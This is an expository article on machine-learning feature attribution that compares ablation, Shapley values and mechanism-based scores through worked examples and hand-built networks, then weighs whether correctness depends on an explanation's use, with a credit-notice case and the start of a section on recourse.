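# How the use of an explanation decides which feature attribution is correct: recourse, debugging and auditing

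## Feature attribution and why full knowledge of a network does not settle it

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score meant to show how much that input contributed to a particular output. The inputs are called features. In a credit model they might be income, age and outstanding debt. In an image classifier they are pixels, and in a language model they are the words, or pieces of words, in the prompt.

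People want such scores for different reasons. Someone refused a loan may want to know what to change to get it next time (recourse). An engineer may want to know which internal steps of the network led to a wrong answer (debugging), and an auditor may want to know how much a decision depended on a feature such as a postcode (auditing).

Computer scientists have published dozens of methods for computing the scores, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the problem to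 the field's lack of an agreed definition of "attribution".

Feature attribution methods disagree even about a network whose every weight a person has chosen, so not knowing what a trained network does cannot fully explain their disagreement. This is the starting point for the view that the use of an explanation decides which attribution is correct.

### Ablation, reference and Shapley value

Most attributions compare the output on the actual input with the output on another input or on a distribution of other inputs. That other input or distribution is the reference, also called the baseline or background.

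Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ as a running example. For inputs of 0 or 1, it works like an alarm that sounds only if two switches are both on. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0), so the difference to explain is 1.

Ablation removes a feature, or sets it to its reference value, and measures how much the output changes. Turning x₁ off lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1. The same is true of x₂, so the scores are (1, 1), which add up to twice the difference being explained.

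The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, shares the difference out instead. Start at the reference, give the features their actual values one at a time, note how much the output changes at each step, and average over all the orders in which this could happen. Here there are two orders. If x₁ goes first, it adds 0 and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ goes first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 1. Each feature averages 1/2. For d features the general formula is

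φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Since d features form 2ᵈ sets, exact calculation generally becomes infeasible above about 20 features, and practical methods approximate.

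Shapley values always sum to the output minus the output at the reference. This property is called completeness, and it belongs to a short list of axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. Ablation scores lack it. Neither rule has made a mistake about the alarm, though: it is true that turning off either switch silences it, and it is true that each switch adds 1/2 on average. (With (1, 0) as the reference, x₂ would get all the credit, because x₁ never changes.)

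### AttributionLab: networks with hand-set weights

Earlier attempts to test which attributions are right mostly modified the data. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, altered datasets so they would know in advance which features a trained model ought to rely on, then checked whether attribution methods identified those features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *AttributionLab* that a trained model may not rely on the features its designers had in mind. They cite what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many models can reach the same accuracy while using different information.

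Zhang and colleagues made one image for each of two classes. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network trained on the pair classified both correctly. They then cut each image in two, so that one half held only the central object and the other only the object at the edge. The network still scored 100% on the edge objects, but only 50%, which is chance, on the central ones. Anyone who had taken both objects as the ground truth would have marked down an attribution method for leaving out the central objects, even though the network did not use them.

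So they set the weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and must identify which patch colour covers the most pixels. The first step is a colour detector made of ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For a whole number x, the expression ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the test for "greater than 127" from the test for "greater than 126" gives 1 only when x is exactly 127. Three such checks, one each for red, green and blue, make a detector that outputs 1 for one exact colour and 0 for every other. The second step adds up the detector outputs for each colour. A softmax, the standard function that turns a list of totals into probabilities, gives the answer.

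These networks are comparable in size to small conventional image classifiers. A network related to the colour network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number (30 by default). It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. ResNet-8, one such classifier, has 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

Two properties of the design determine what Zhang and colleagues call the ground truth. Sensitivity means that adding any foreground pixel to the background, or removing one, changes the output, so no foreground pixel may score zero. Symmetry means that each such change has an equal effect, so all foreground pixels must have scores of the same magnitude. Because softmax outputs sum to 1, pixels of the losing colours lower the winning colour's output. The ground truth is therefore +1 for every pixel of the winning colour, −1 for every pixel of another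 patch colour and 0 for the background, which has no effect on the output.

Much of this is a decision. Sensitivity and symmetry are both claims about what happens when one pixel is added or removed, so ablation is already built into them. Giving every pixel of a losing colour the same −1 records the direction of its effect but not the size. After the softmax, removing a pixel from a losing colour changes the winner's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with that colour's total. When the winner is well ahead, a pixel of the runner-up has about 22,000 times the effect of a pixel of a colour with ten fewer pixels, yet both get −1. This simplification may well be sensible for a mask, but it was chosen by a person who knew the whole network.

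Zhang and colleagues count an attribution method as faithful over a class of networks only if its agreement with the ground truth reaches a threshold on every network in the class. One network below the threshold is enough to fail a method, but no number of hand-set examples can certify it, because the other networks in the class remain untested. DeepSHAP, an approximation to the Shapley value for deep networks, passed at their threshold of 0.5 when they ignored the sign of the scores. It failed when they compared positive and negative scores separately, because it found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. *Tracr* (2023), which introduced a compiler from readable programs to the weights of a transformer (the architecture behind language models), similarly describes experiments on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

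A failing mark also depends on the chosen ground truth, because a method built on another definition of credit could fail even if it applies that definition correctly.

### Where the rules agree, and where they start to part

This worry does not apply to a plain count, such as the total for one colour before the softmax. Each of the n pixels of that colour is a feature that is either present or painted over with the background.

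- Ablation: remove one pixel and the total falls from n to n − 1, so each pixel scores 1.
- Mechanism, the internal steps by which the network gets its output: each pixel puts a single 1 into the sum, so each pixel scores 1.
- Shapley value: in whatever order the pixels arrive, each one raises the total by 1, so each pixel scores 1.

Even the details of the wiring make no difference. Zhang and colleagues built one counter in which all weights are 1 and another with uneven weights spread over two layers. In the second, a pixel's signal takes several routes, but the weights are set so that the routes always add up to 1.

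The methods agree because a linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so no feature's effect depends on any other feature. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) states formally that, with a reference of zero, ablation, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the gradient multiplied by the input all give exact Shapley values on a linear model but differ from one another on non-linear ones. Consistent with this, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran seven methods on a network with hand-set weights that computes a weighted sum. Six matched the ground truth to three decimal places, and the seventh, a version of LIME that shrinks small scores, had an error of 0.005.

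Ablation and the Shapley value disagree on Zhang and colleagues' own remainder network, which outputs the remainder after dividing the number of white pixels by 30. For an image with 100 white pixels, it outputs 10. Removing one white pixel lowers the output to 9, so ablation gives each pixel 1. The Shapley value divides the output of 10 equally among the 100 interchangeable pixels, so each gets 0.1. For an image with 90 white pixels, the output is 0, and removing one raises it to 29. Ablation then gives each pixel −29 and the Shapley value gives each pixel 0, while the published ground truth still gives each pixel 1. The rules treat all white pixels alike here, but not in the next example.

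### Two networks that compute the same maximum

The following case is an invention for this text and comes from no published benchmark. A bank has two warning signs for fraud, a and b, and its system raises a flag equal to the larger of them, max(a, b). A customer has a = b = 1, so the flag is 1. An engineer can write this function as a small network in two ways:

N1 = a + ReLU(b − a)

N2 = b + ReLU(a − b)

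N1 starts with a and adds any amount by which b exceeds a, while N2 starts with b and adds any amount by which a exceeds b. They give the same output for every pair of real numbers.

Lowering either a or b alone to 0 leaves the flag at 1, because the other feature is enough to keep it there, so ablation gives (0, 0). In N1, the term a supplies the whole output and the ReLU supplies 0, which gives (1, 0). In N2, b supplies the whole output, which gives (0, 1). For the Shapley value with reference (0, 0), the feature added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 1/2.

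| Rule | Scores (a, b) in N1 | Scores (a, b) in N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: change one feature alone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mechanism: read off the internal terms | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The attributions also differ when a and b are not exactly tied. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, ablation gives (0.1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.55, 0.45). The internal terms of N1 still give (1, 0). In N2, the term b contributes 0.9 and the correction that a triggers contributes 0.1, so the scores are (0.1, 0.9). Exact ties are also ordinary when the warning signs are yes-or-no, since any customer who shows both signs is at (1, 1).

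The row for mechanism allows more than one attribution rule. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, gives two rules for sending credit backwards through a ReLU. In the paper's comparison on a network that computes min(i₁, i₂), the smaller of two inputs, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. The RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative influences separately, gives half to each. For N1 at (1, 1), again with reference (0, 0), Rescale gives (1, 0), on the usual convention that a ReLU has slope zero at zero. RevealCancel counts b's upward push on the ReLU separately from a's downward push, and gives (1/2, 1/2). So even for a network with one ReLU, "follow the mechanism" does not determine a single attribution. The paper leaves open how best to send credit through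 a max.

Whether the inner workings of a network matter depends on what someone wants to know about it. An engineer who has to repair N1, for example, needs to know that it isn't N2. Some people would still remove the mechanism row altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper behind Integrated Gradients, requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, on the ground that differences in implementation are unimportant. An experiment in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives this view some support. It used VGG19, a standard image classifier, in a set-up where parts of the input have no connection to the output. Two added neurons collected signals from the disconnected parts with opposite signs, so that the signals cancelled in the next layer and the function stayed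 the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards layer by layer, then moved nearly all of its scores to the disconnected parts, because the version tested follows only positive contributions and misses the cancellation. This result counts against that way of following a mechanism, but not against taking the mechanism into account at all.

Striking out that row would in any case leave (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

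XAI-Units also uses hand-set networks and also has to decide how to define the correct attribution. For the weighted sum, Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by ablating one feature at a time. When one feature cancels another, they ablate the cancelling feature first and score the cancelled feature with the other still removed. When a yes-or-no feature switches the weight on a number, they reverse the order and ablate the number first. For a single OR, which is equivalent to a max of yes-or-no features, they divide the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip together. They offer no ground truth for Boolean formulas in general, because they find it hard to define a reference.

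Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the choices affect how attribution methods are marked. Suppose the number is 1 and the switch is on, which raises the weight on the number from 1 to 3, so the output is 3. Lee and colleagues' order of ablation gives the number a score of 3 and the switch a score of 0. The Shapley value averages both orders, giving the number 2 and the switch 1. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore be marked wrong on this network. Lee and colleagues' measured errors are consistent with this, at 0.073 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling and 0.000 for Integrated Gradients.

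There is nothing left to discover about N1 and N2. Anyone can read the weights, calculate the output for any pair of numbers, follow each internal term and work out the effect of changing one feature or both. Every entry in the table is correct arithmetic about the same two networks, but these facts do not determine which rule should turn them into one score for a and one for b. Zhang and colleagues had a different kind of problem. They did not know which objects their trained network used, and they found out by cutting the images in half. No such experiment can decide between (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) for N1, because people who defend either answer expect the same result from every experiment on the network.

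## Three views of what makes an attribution correct

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from disagreements like the one over N1. Some think that one rule is correct and that a few mathematical conditions are enough to identify it. Others think a rule can only be correct for a particular use. A third group would stop scoring features and instead change the model's inputs and report what happens to the output.

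Part of the disagreement is philosophical. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compared four gradient-based attribution methods in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (a gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes). On their reading, the plain gradient method assumes that an explanation exists and that anyone can compute it in full, while Integrated Gradients assumes that an input can be explained only relative to a reference. People who argue over which method is better may be looking for different things.

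### One attribution is correct

Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as the problem of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Anyone who accepts that definition can ask what a fair split would look like and write the requirements down as axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state four standard ones for machine-learning models:

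- Completeness, which they call efficiency: the scores add up to the difference being explained.
- Zero score for an unused feature: if changing a feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features have, it scores 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features leaves the function unchanged, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.
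- Linearity: if one model's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

These are hard to object to individually. Linearity, for example, matters for a random forest. The forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it would be odd if a feature's score in the forest differed from the average of its scores in the trees.

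When each feature is either present or absent, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a proof based on functions that output 1 when every feature in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. For each such function, features outside T don't affect the output, so they score 0. Features in T are interchangeable, so they score equally, and since the scores must add up to 1, each scores 1 divided by the size of T. Every other function of present and absent features can be written as a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way, so linearity determines its scores too.

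On this view, the fraud flag max(a, b) has only one correct attribution. With both signs present and (0, 0) as the reference, the flag equals "a is present" plus "b is present" minus "both are present". The first term adds 1 to the score for a, the second adds 0, and the third subtracts 1/2, so a scores 1/2. The same reasoning gives b a score of 1/2. The other answers each break a requirement. Ablation's (0, 0) breaks completeness because the scores account for none of the flag's rise from 0 to 1. The internal terms of N1 give (1, 0), which breaks symmetry because swapping a and b does not change the maximum.

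Using a single rule makes attributions comparable across models. N1 and N2 get the same Shapley values, so a bank that replaces one with the other has no change in attributions to explain. Methods that work layer by layer can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product x₁·x₂·x₃, where every input is 1 and the reference is 0. They apply DeepSHAP, which computes Shapley values one layer at a time. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the scores are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The Shapley values of the whole function are 1/3 for each feature in either order.

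Scores can be comparable across models without being equal. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that tree-based and linear models get systematically different SHAP scores even when their predictions are identical, and attributes the difference to the type of model. A defender of the Shapley value can accept this finding, because the exact calculation uses only the model's outputs on the actual input and on mixtures of that input with the reference. If two models agree on the data but their scores differ, either the models disagree on some of those mixtures or the software treated missing features differently for the two. In the first case, the different scores reflect a real difference between the models.

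The other advantage is that nobody can choose the rule that gives the answer they want. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), who do not hold this view, warn that because methods disagree, a company that has to explain a decision can pick whichever explanation suits it. A bank that would rather not discuss sign b could publish (1, 0) for its fraud flag, and no customer could show that the arithmetic was wrong. If everyone had agreed on the Shapley value beforehand, the bank could not do this. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) calls the control and uniqueness that the axioms offer "coveted properties for many applications", although it also argues that the axioms are often too restrictive.

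Researchers have had to repair some of the mathematics. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, claimed that their other conditions already implied symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, a method that always adds the features of x₁·x₂·x₃ in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the change it makes. The method satisfies the other conditions, but it gives all the credit to the last feature, so its result is not the Shapley value. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the Shapley value is the only solution when a restricted form of symmetry is included among the conditions.

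Sundararajan and Najmi find it more troubling that the theorem applies to a set function, v(S), which gives the output when only the features in S are present. A trained model has no such function because it takes a complete input, so someone has to decide what it means for income or age to be absent. They list seven published approaches that use the Shapley value or an extension of it to explain single predictions. The theorem gives one answer for each choice of v, and they call the uniqueness result "meaningless" because these answers differ.

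The two-switch alarm can illustrate their example. Suppose both switches are on in half the data and both are off in the other half. Averaging the results over these reference cases gives each switch a score of 1/4. Treating the switches as independent, each on half the time, and averaging over the four combinations gives each a score of 3/8. The alarm, the input, the data and the Shapley formula are the same in both calculations. A related choice, whether to fill in missing features independently of the known ones or according to their correlations, matters a great deal in auditing. Researchers have not agreed on a choice either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the version based on correlations standard and sets the alternative aside, while Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a single fixed reference, which they call Baseline Shapley.

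Even with a fixed reference, there is still a choice of method when features can take more than two values. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ is 216 at the input (5, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). Baseline Shapley moves each feature from 0 to its full value in one jump and gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Integrated Gradients moves both features together along a straight line and gives 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy all four axioms, as do infinitely many others. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add the condition that changing a feature's units must not change its score, which both methods also satisfy. A further condition can single out either method, but it isn't obvious which condition to choose. Baseline Shapley becomes unique if raising a feature must never lower its score when the function never falls as that feature rises. Integrated Gradients becomes unique if, instead, the scores must be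 proportional to the feature values whenever the function depends only on the features' sum and the reference is zero (in the example, 180 to 36 is 5 to 1).

A regulator could still require everyone to use one version of the Shapley value and one published reference. Scores would then be comparable, and people couldn't pick whichever method gave the scores they wanted. But this would not make the scores correct, and the regulator would need a reason to choose one reference over another. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reason that depends on how the explanation will be used. For someone refused a loan, they would choose a reference with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

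### The use decides

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, regard the idea of "purpose-free" explanations as the most important misconception in research on explainable AI (XAI). A typical paper, as they describe it, calls models black boxes, presents a formalism and some attractive pictures, and then outperforms rival methods on a self-made benchmark, without explaining what anyone could do with the result. They want each method to have at least one purpose, though it may have several, and an argument that the method serves it. Since the field has no accepted definition of an explanation, they think that only a purpose connects a method with the world.

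They also reject the idea that one method, with the right settings, could be best for every purpose. Their example is age, which a person cannot change to get a better decision next time, so an explanation meant for recourse should leave it out. But for someone who suspects discrimination and wants to contest the decision, age may be the most important part of the explanation.

When features interact, one list of scores doesn't work for both uses, even if the person seeking recourse crosses out features they can't change, such as age. In the two-switch alarm, the scores are (1/2, 1/2). If x₁ is stuck on, crossing it out leaves x₂ with 1/2, but turning x₂ off would lower the output by 1. Getting that number requires a different attribution, computed with x₁ held at its actual value from the start.

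Freiesleben and König argue that once a method's purpose is clear, it is also clear how to evaluate it. If a method is meant for debugging, researchers can test whether it helps developers find bugs. If two methods estimate the same quantity, researchers can compare their speed and accuracy. Freiesleben and König also argue that critics are mistaken to call methods such as SHAP wrong. In their view, SHAP describes a particular aspect of the model, and problems arise when people think it describes something else.

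Haufe and colleagues propose a similar programme with more emphasis on mathematics. They complain that researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for a problem afterwards. LIME's inventors, for instance, never defined which features it should highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted. Axioms don't provide such a definition, because they work as sanity checks and don't state what a correct explanation would be.

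Haufe and colleagues propose a six-step process. Researchers would find out what information the people concerned need, turn those needs into formal problems, and design methods to solve them. They would then analyse the methods theoretically, test them on data with known answers, and only then work on further qualities such as robustness. Haufe and colleagues expect this to produce several "use-case-dependent notions of explanation correctness" instead of one.

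Haufe and colleagues hold that no single explanation can answer the questions of a regulator, a physician and a developer. The regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. The physician wants to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and the developer wants to know which features a model uses at all, so as to drop the rest. The regulator also has to know something about the data, since a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute either because the attribute predicts performance or because the model subtracts its influence from another feature. Statisticians call a feature used in the second way a suppressor variable, and it causes particular trouble in debugging.

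People can need different explanations of the same event. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs. The owner wants to know that the car acted to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the decision and who must pay for the wall.

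There is some evidence of how far current practice is from this ideal. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and reported the results in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. When asked how they chose a method, 18 of the 34 mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, and 10 mentioned rigorous research. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The team also had a language model read 617 conference papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% of them as proposing a new method and 11% as giving any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. In a check of 25 of its answers, the model agreed with human readers 88% of the time.

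The survey is small, and people who like explanation methods may have been more willing to answer it. It also supports more than one view. Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions that depend on what the explanation is for, and accept that the 16 techniques may partly reflect sensible choices for different tasks. Someone who thinks there is one correct attribution could cite the same number as a reason to have a standard.

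Philosophers of science have had this argument before. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, take what they call a "strongly pluralist stance". They draw partly on pragmatists, who treat explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. Someone who asks why there is a rainbow may want the laws of optics from which it follows, or a description of how sunlight enters raindrops and bends. Both answers are good. Yet Schuster and Boge also want different methods to agree before anyone trusts an explanation, which seems to conflict with pluralism. They avoid a contradiction by asking for agreement only in comparable contexts. This restriction matters because ablation and the Shapley value give different results for the fraud flag even though both are calculated correctly. Disagreement is therefore a sign of error only between methods used to answer the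 same question.

The thesis is that an attribution is correct relative to a question, a set of allowed changes, a reference and a form of answer. The allowed changes, also called the intervention family, are those whose effects the scores have to predict, such as changing one input at a time or cutting a connection inside the network. The form of answer might be a drop in output, a ranking, or shares that add up to a total. Specifying these four things for the fraud flag at (1, 1) matches each rule to a different question.

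| Question | Allowed changes | Reference | Form of answer | Scores (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the flag fall if the customer clears one sign? | Set one sign to 0 and keep the other | 0 for the cleared sign | Drop in output | (0, 0) |
| How much of the rise in the flag should count towards each sign? | Add the signs in either order | (0, 0) | Average rise, summing to the total | (1/2, 1/2) |
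| Which internal term of N1 carries the flag? | Set one term to 0 and keep the other | 0 for the removed term | Drop in output | (1, 0) |

An attribution can still be wrong under this thesis, though a critic may suspect otherwise because one can always invent a question to fit it. If a customer asks how far the flag would fall after clearing one sign, (1/2, 1/2) is a false answer, and running the model once shows this. There may also be no reason for anyone to ask the invented question, and Freiesleben and König advise discarding any technique whose inventor can't think of a context where it would help.

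### Scores should give way to direct tests

If someone has to state the question before a score can be correct, the score may be unnecessary, because a person who knows exactly what they want to know about a model can often find out by running it. For the fraud flag at (1, 1), four outputs answer every question about clearing signs. The flag is 1 with both signs, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. The bank can tell the customer that clearing one sign will not remove the flag and that clearing both will. This is true for both N1 and N2, and it doesn't depend on accepting an axiom.

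Compressing those outputs into two scores loses information. The flag max(a, b), the alarm a·b and the plain average (a + b)/2 all output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and all treat a and b alike, so each has the Shapley value (1/2, 1/2). But if a drops from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1, the flag stays at 1, the alarm falls to 0 and the average falls to 1/2. Someone who has only the scores can't tell which of these will happen, but could find out by running the model once. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues have proved an impossibility theorem about what complete and linear scores can reveal in general. An extra score for the interaction between a and b would distinguish the three functions, but with two features this amounts to reporting all four outputs in another notation.

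The usual ways of evaluating attributions also support direct testing. Researchers often check supposedly important words by deleting them and seeing whether the model's output falls (comprehensiveness), or by keeping only those words and seeing whether the output stays about the same (sufficiency). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight such measures in a common form. Each uses the model's outputs on altered inputs, usually comparing them with its output on the actual input. The paper also proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three.

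The fraud flag shows how such a clash arises. Suppose an explanation names a as the important sign. If only a is kept, the flag stays at 1, so the explanation passes for sufficiency. If only a is deleted, the flag also stays at 1, so the explanation fails for comprehensiveness. These results conflict as grades for one explanation, but they are consistent as facts about the model, because a is enough to raise the flag but not necessary. Shanklin and colleagues respond by asking which measure suits the use. A supporter of direct tests would ask why anyone should compute a score and then run the model to check it, when running the model already answers the question.

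Direct tests can also require few runs of the model. With 20 features, testing each one alone takes 21 runs, including one on the original input, and testing every pair takes another 190. Computing an exact Shapley value would take about a million, though approximations need fewer. Anyone with access to the model can also dispute a test result by repeating the run.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations exceptionally clear because these explanations have a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Such an explanation is the result of a search through the model's outputs and contains no attribution scores.

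Direct tests are harder to use when the investigator does not know what to ask. A prompt of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words, so an investigator who suspects that some pair caused a strange answer needs a way to decide which pairs to test first. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, and many of them presumably did not start with a yes-or-no question. Attribution scores can roughly indicate where to look. A supporter of direct tests can accept this use of scores, as long as the conclusion rests on a test and not on the scores.

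A test also needs an altered input, so it again requires choosing a reference. Removing an applicant's income has no obvious meaning, unlike clearing a warning sign. Freiesleben and König warn against probing models with inputs unlike any in their training data, where models that fit the data equally well give different outputs. A test on a jobless 25-year-old with a 30-year mortgage history will correctly show what the model does with that input, but the result may have no bearing on a real applicant.

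Running the model can't answer questions about the world that produced the data either. The regulator in the hiring example can find out that the output changes with a protected attribute, but Haufe and colleagues point out that the reason lies partly in how that attribute relates to the other features and to performance at work. Schuster and Boge also object to the argument that enough testing makes it less important to understand a system, because nobody has said how to judge when the tests are sufficient and sufficiently varied.

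### Where the views part

The three views differ on what happens once someone has specified what an explanation is for. The clearest example is American lending, where a creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Baseline Shapley, with an approved applicant as the reference, and the bank later applied for a patent. Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the procedure's choices can be justified by the purpose of the notice.

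The purpose of the notice does much to determine the reference. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should be someone who was approved. It should preferably be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to teach applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for such a reference, but their illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

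Knowing the purpose of an explanation helps much less in deciding how to treat features that interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a higher score means a greater risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. Choosing the pair of corrections that lowers the score most gives a third answer, late payments and either credit history or credit use, which together remove 7 points.

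| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons in the notice | Fall in score if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest fall from correcting one factor alone | Credit history and credit use | 4 |
| Largest fall from correcting two factors together | Late payments, and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

Changing one factor at a time can also fail, as Shanklin and colleagues note. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, as with the fraud flag. So even when the use is to "tell the applicant the principal reasons", at least three notices are defensible. Someone who believes in one correct attribution would send the notice with the largest Shapley values. Someone who thinks the use decides which attribution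 is correct would say the question is still too vague and ask whether the applicant can correct one factor or two. A supporter of direct tests would list the effects of the corrections, including the joint ones, and leave out the ranking.

The views also differ on whether one set of scores can serve several uses. It can for a linear model, where the main rules agree. Once features interact, only the axiomatic view still holds that a single list can serve everyone. People want such a list for the notice because the law gives it two purposes, to discourage discrimination and to educate the applicant, but these purposes can conflict. To discourage discrimination, the notice must name the applicant's age if age was the ground for refusal, which takes up a line that could have described something the applicant can change. A table of test results serves two readers better, since each can look up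 a different row, but it soon becomes too long for a letter.

If the use decides which attribution is correct, someone has to choose the use. Defenders of a single standard object that a company that may pick the purpose can pick the scores, which is the loophole they wanted to close. Haufe and colleagues would give the choice to panels from several disciplines and professions, informed by interviews and questionnaires. They concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem matches what people wanted to know, so the panels would have to rely on consensus. Even with direct tests, someone has to decide which tests to run. A refused applicant has no access to the bank's model, and the official interpretation of the American rule prescribes no single method for selecting the reasons, so the bank has wide discretion over which question to answer in its notice.

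## What recourse requires of an attribution

A refused applicant can test an explanation by acting on it. If it lists savings, and the applicant saves more but the bank still refuses, the explanation has failed as a guide to recourse, whatever axioms its scores satisfy. This makes an attribution easier to prove wrong for recourse than for most other uses, though more than one attribution may still be right.

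### Scores as directions

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, define what scores must do to provide recourse. A person has features x and could change them to y. Four things describe the person's situation:

- A utility function u(x, y) gives the value to the person of moving from x to y. It could be the model's new output, the rise in the output, or the ratio of the new output to the old one.
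- A threshold τ is the lowest utility that would satisfy the person.
- A reach δ is the greatest distance the person can move, since few people can double their income in a year.
- A constraint set C(x) contains the changes open to the person. It can exclude changes to age, for example, or changes to more than k features at once.

Together they determine the set of inputs that are both reachable and good enough:

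T(x) = { y : ‖y − x‖ ≤ δ, y ∈ C(x), u(x, y) ≥ τ }

An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if its scores point from x towards a member of this set whenever the set has any members:

φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

The definition is deliberately lenient. Any direction that would help is acceptable, and if no direction would help, the scores can be anything. The scores also don't have to specify how far the person should go, because α can be any positive number.

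If an attribution is defined as credit, a positive score for savings means that savings raised the output above its level at the reference, whereas if it is defined as a direction, the same score means that the applicant should save more. People who treat a list of SHAP scores as advice assume that the first meaning implies the second.

Van Erven's attempts to get a new card for the Dutch railways inspired an example. A model accepts a portrait only if the contrast between the person and the background, measured as the squared difference between their average brightness, is high enough. For one rejected portrait, darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted. Yet Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP gave all pixels a tiny negative score, and one version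 of LIME gave them all a large positive one. Brightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the contrast, so none of these attributions would have helped the applicant.

### Why no continuous method always works

Researchers often also want attributions to be robust, so that similar people get similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues interpret robustness as continuity, meaning that the scores must not jump when x changes slightly. They prove that robustness in this sense can conflict with what recourse requires.

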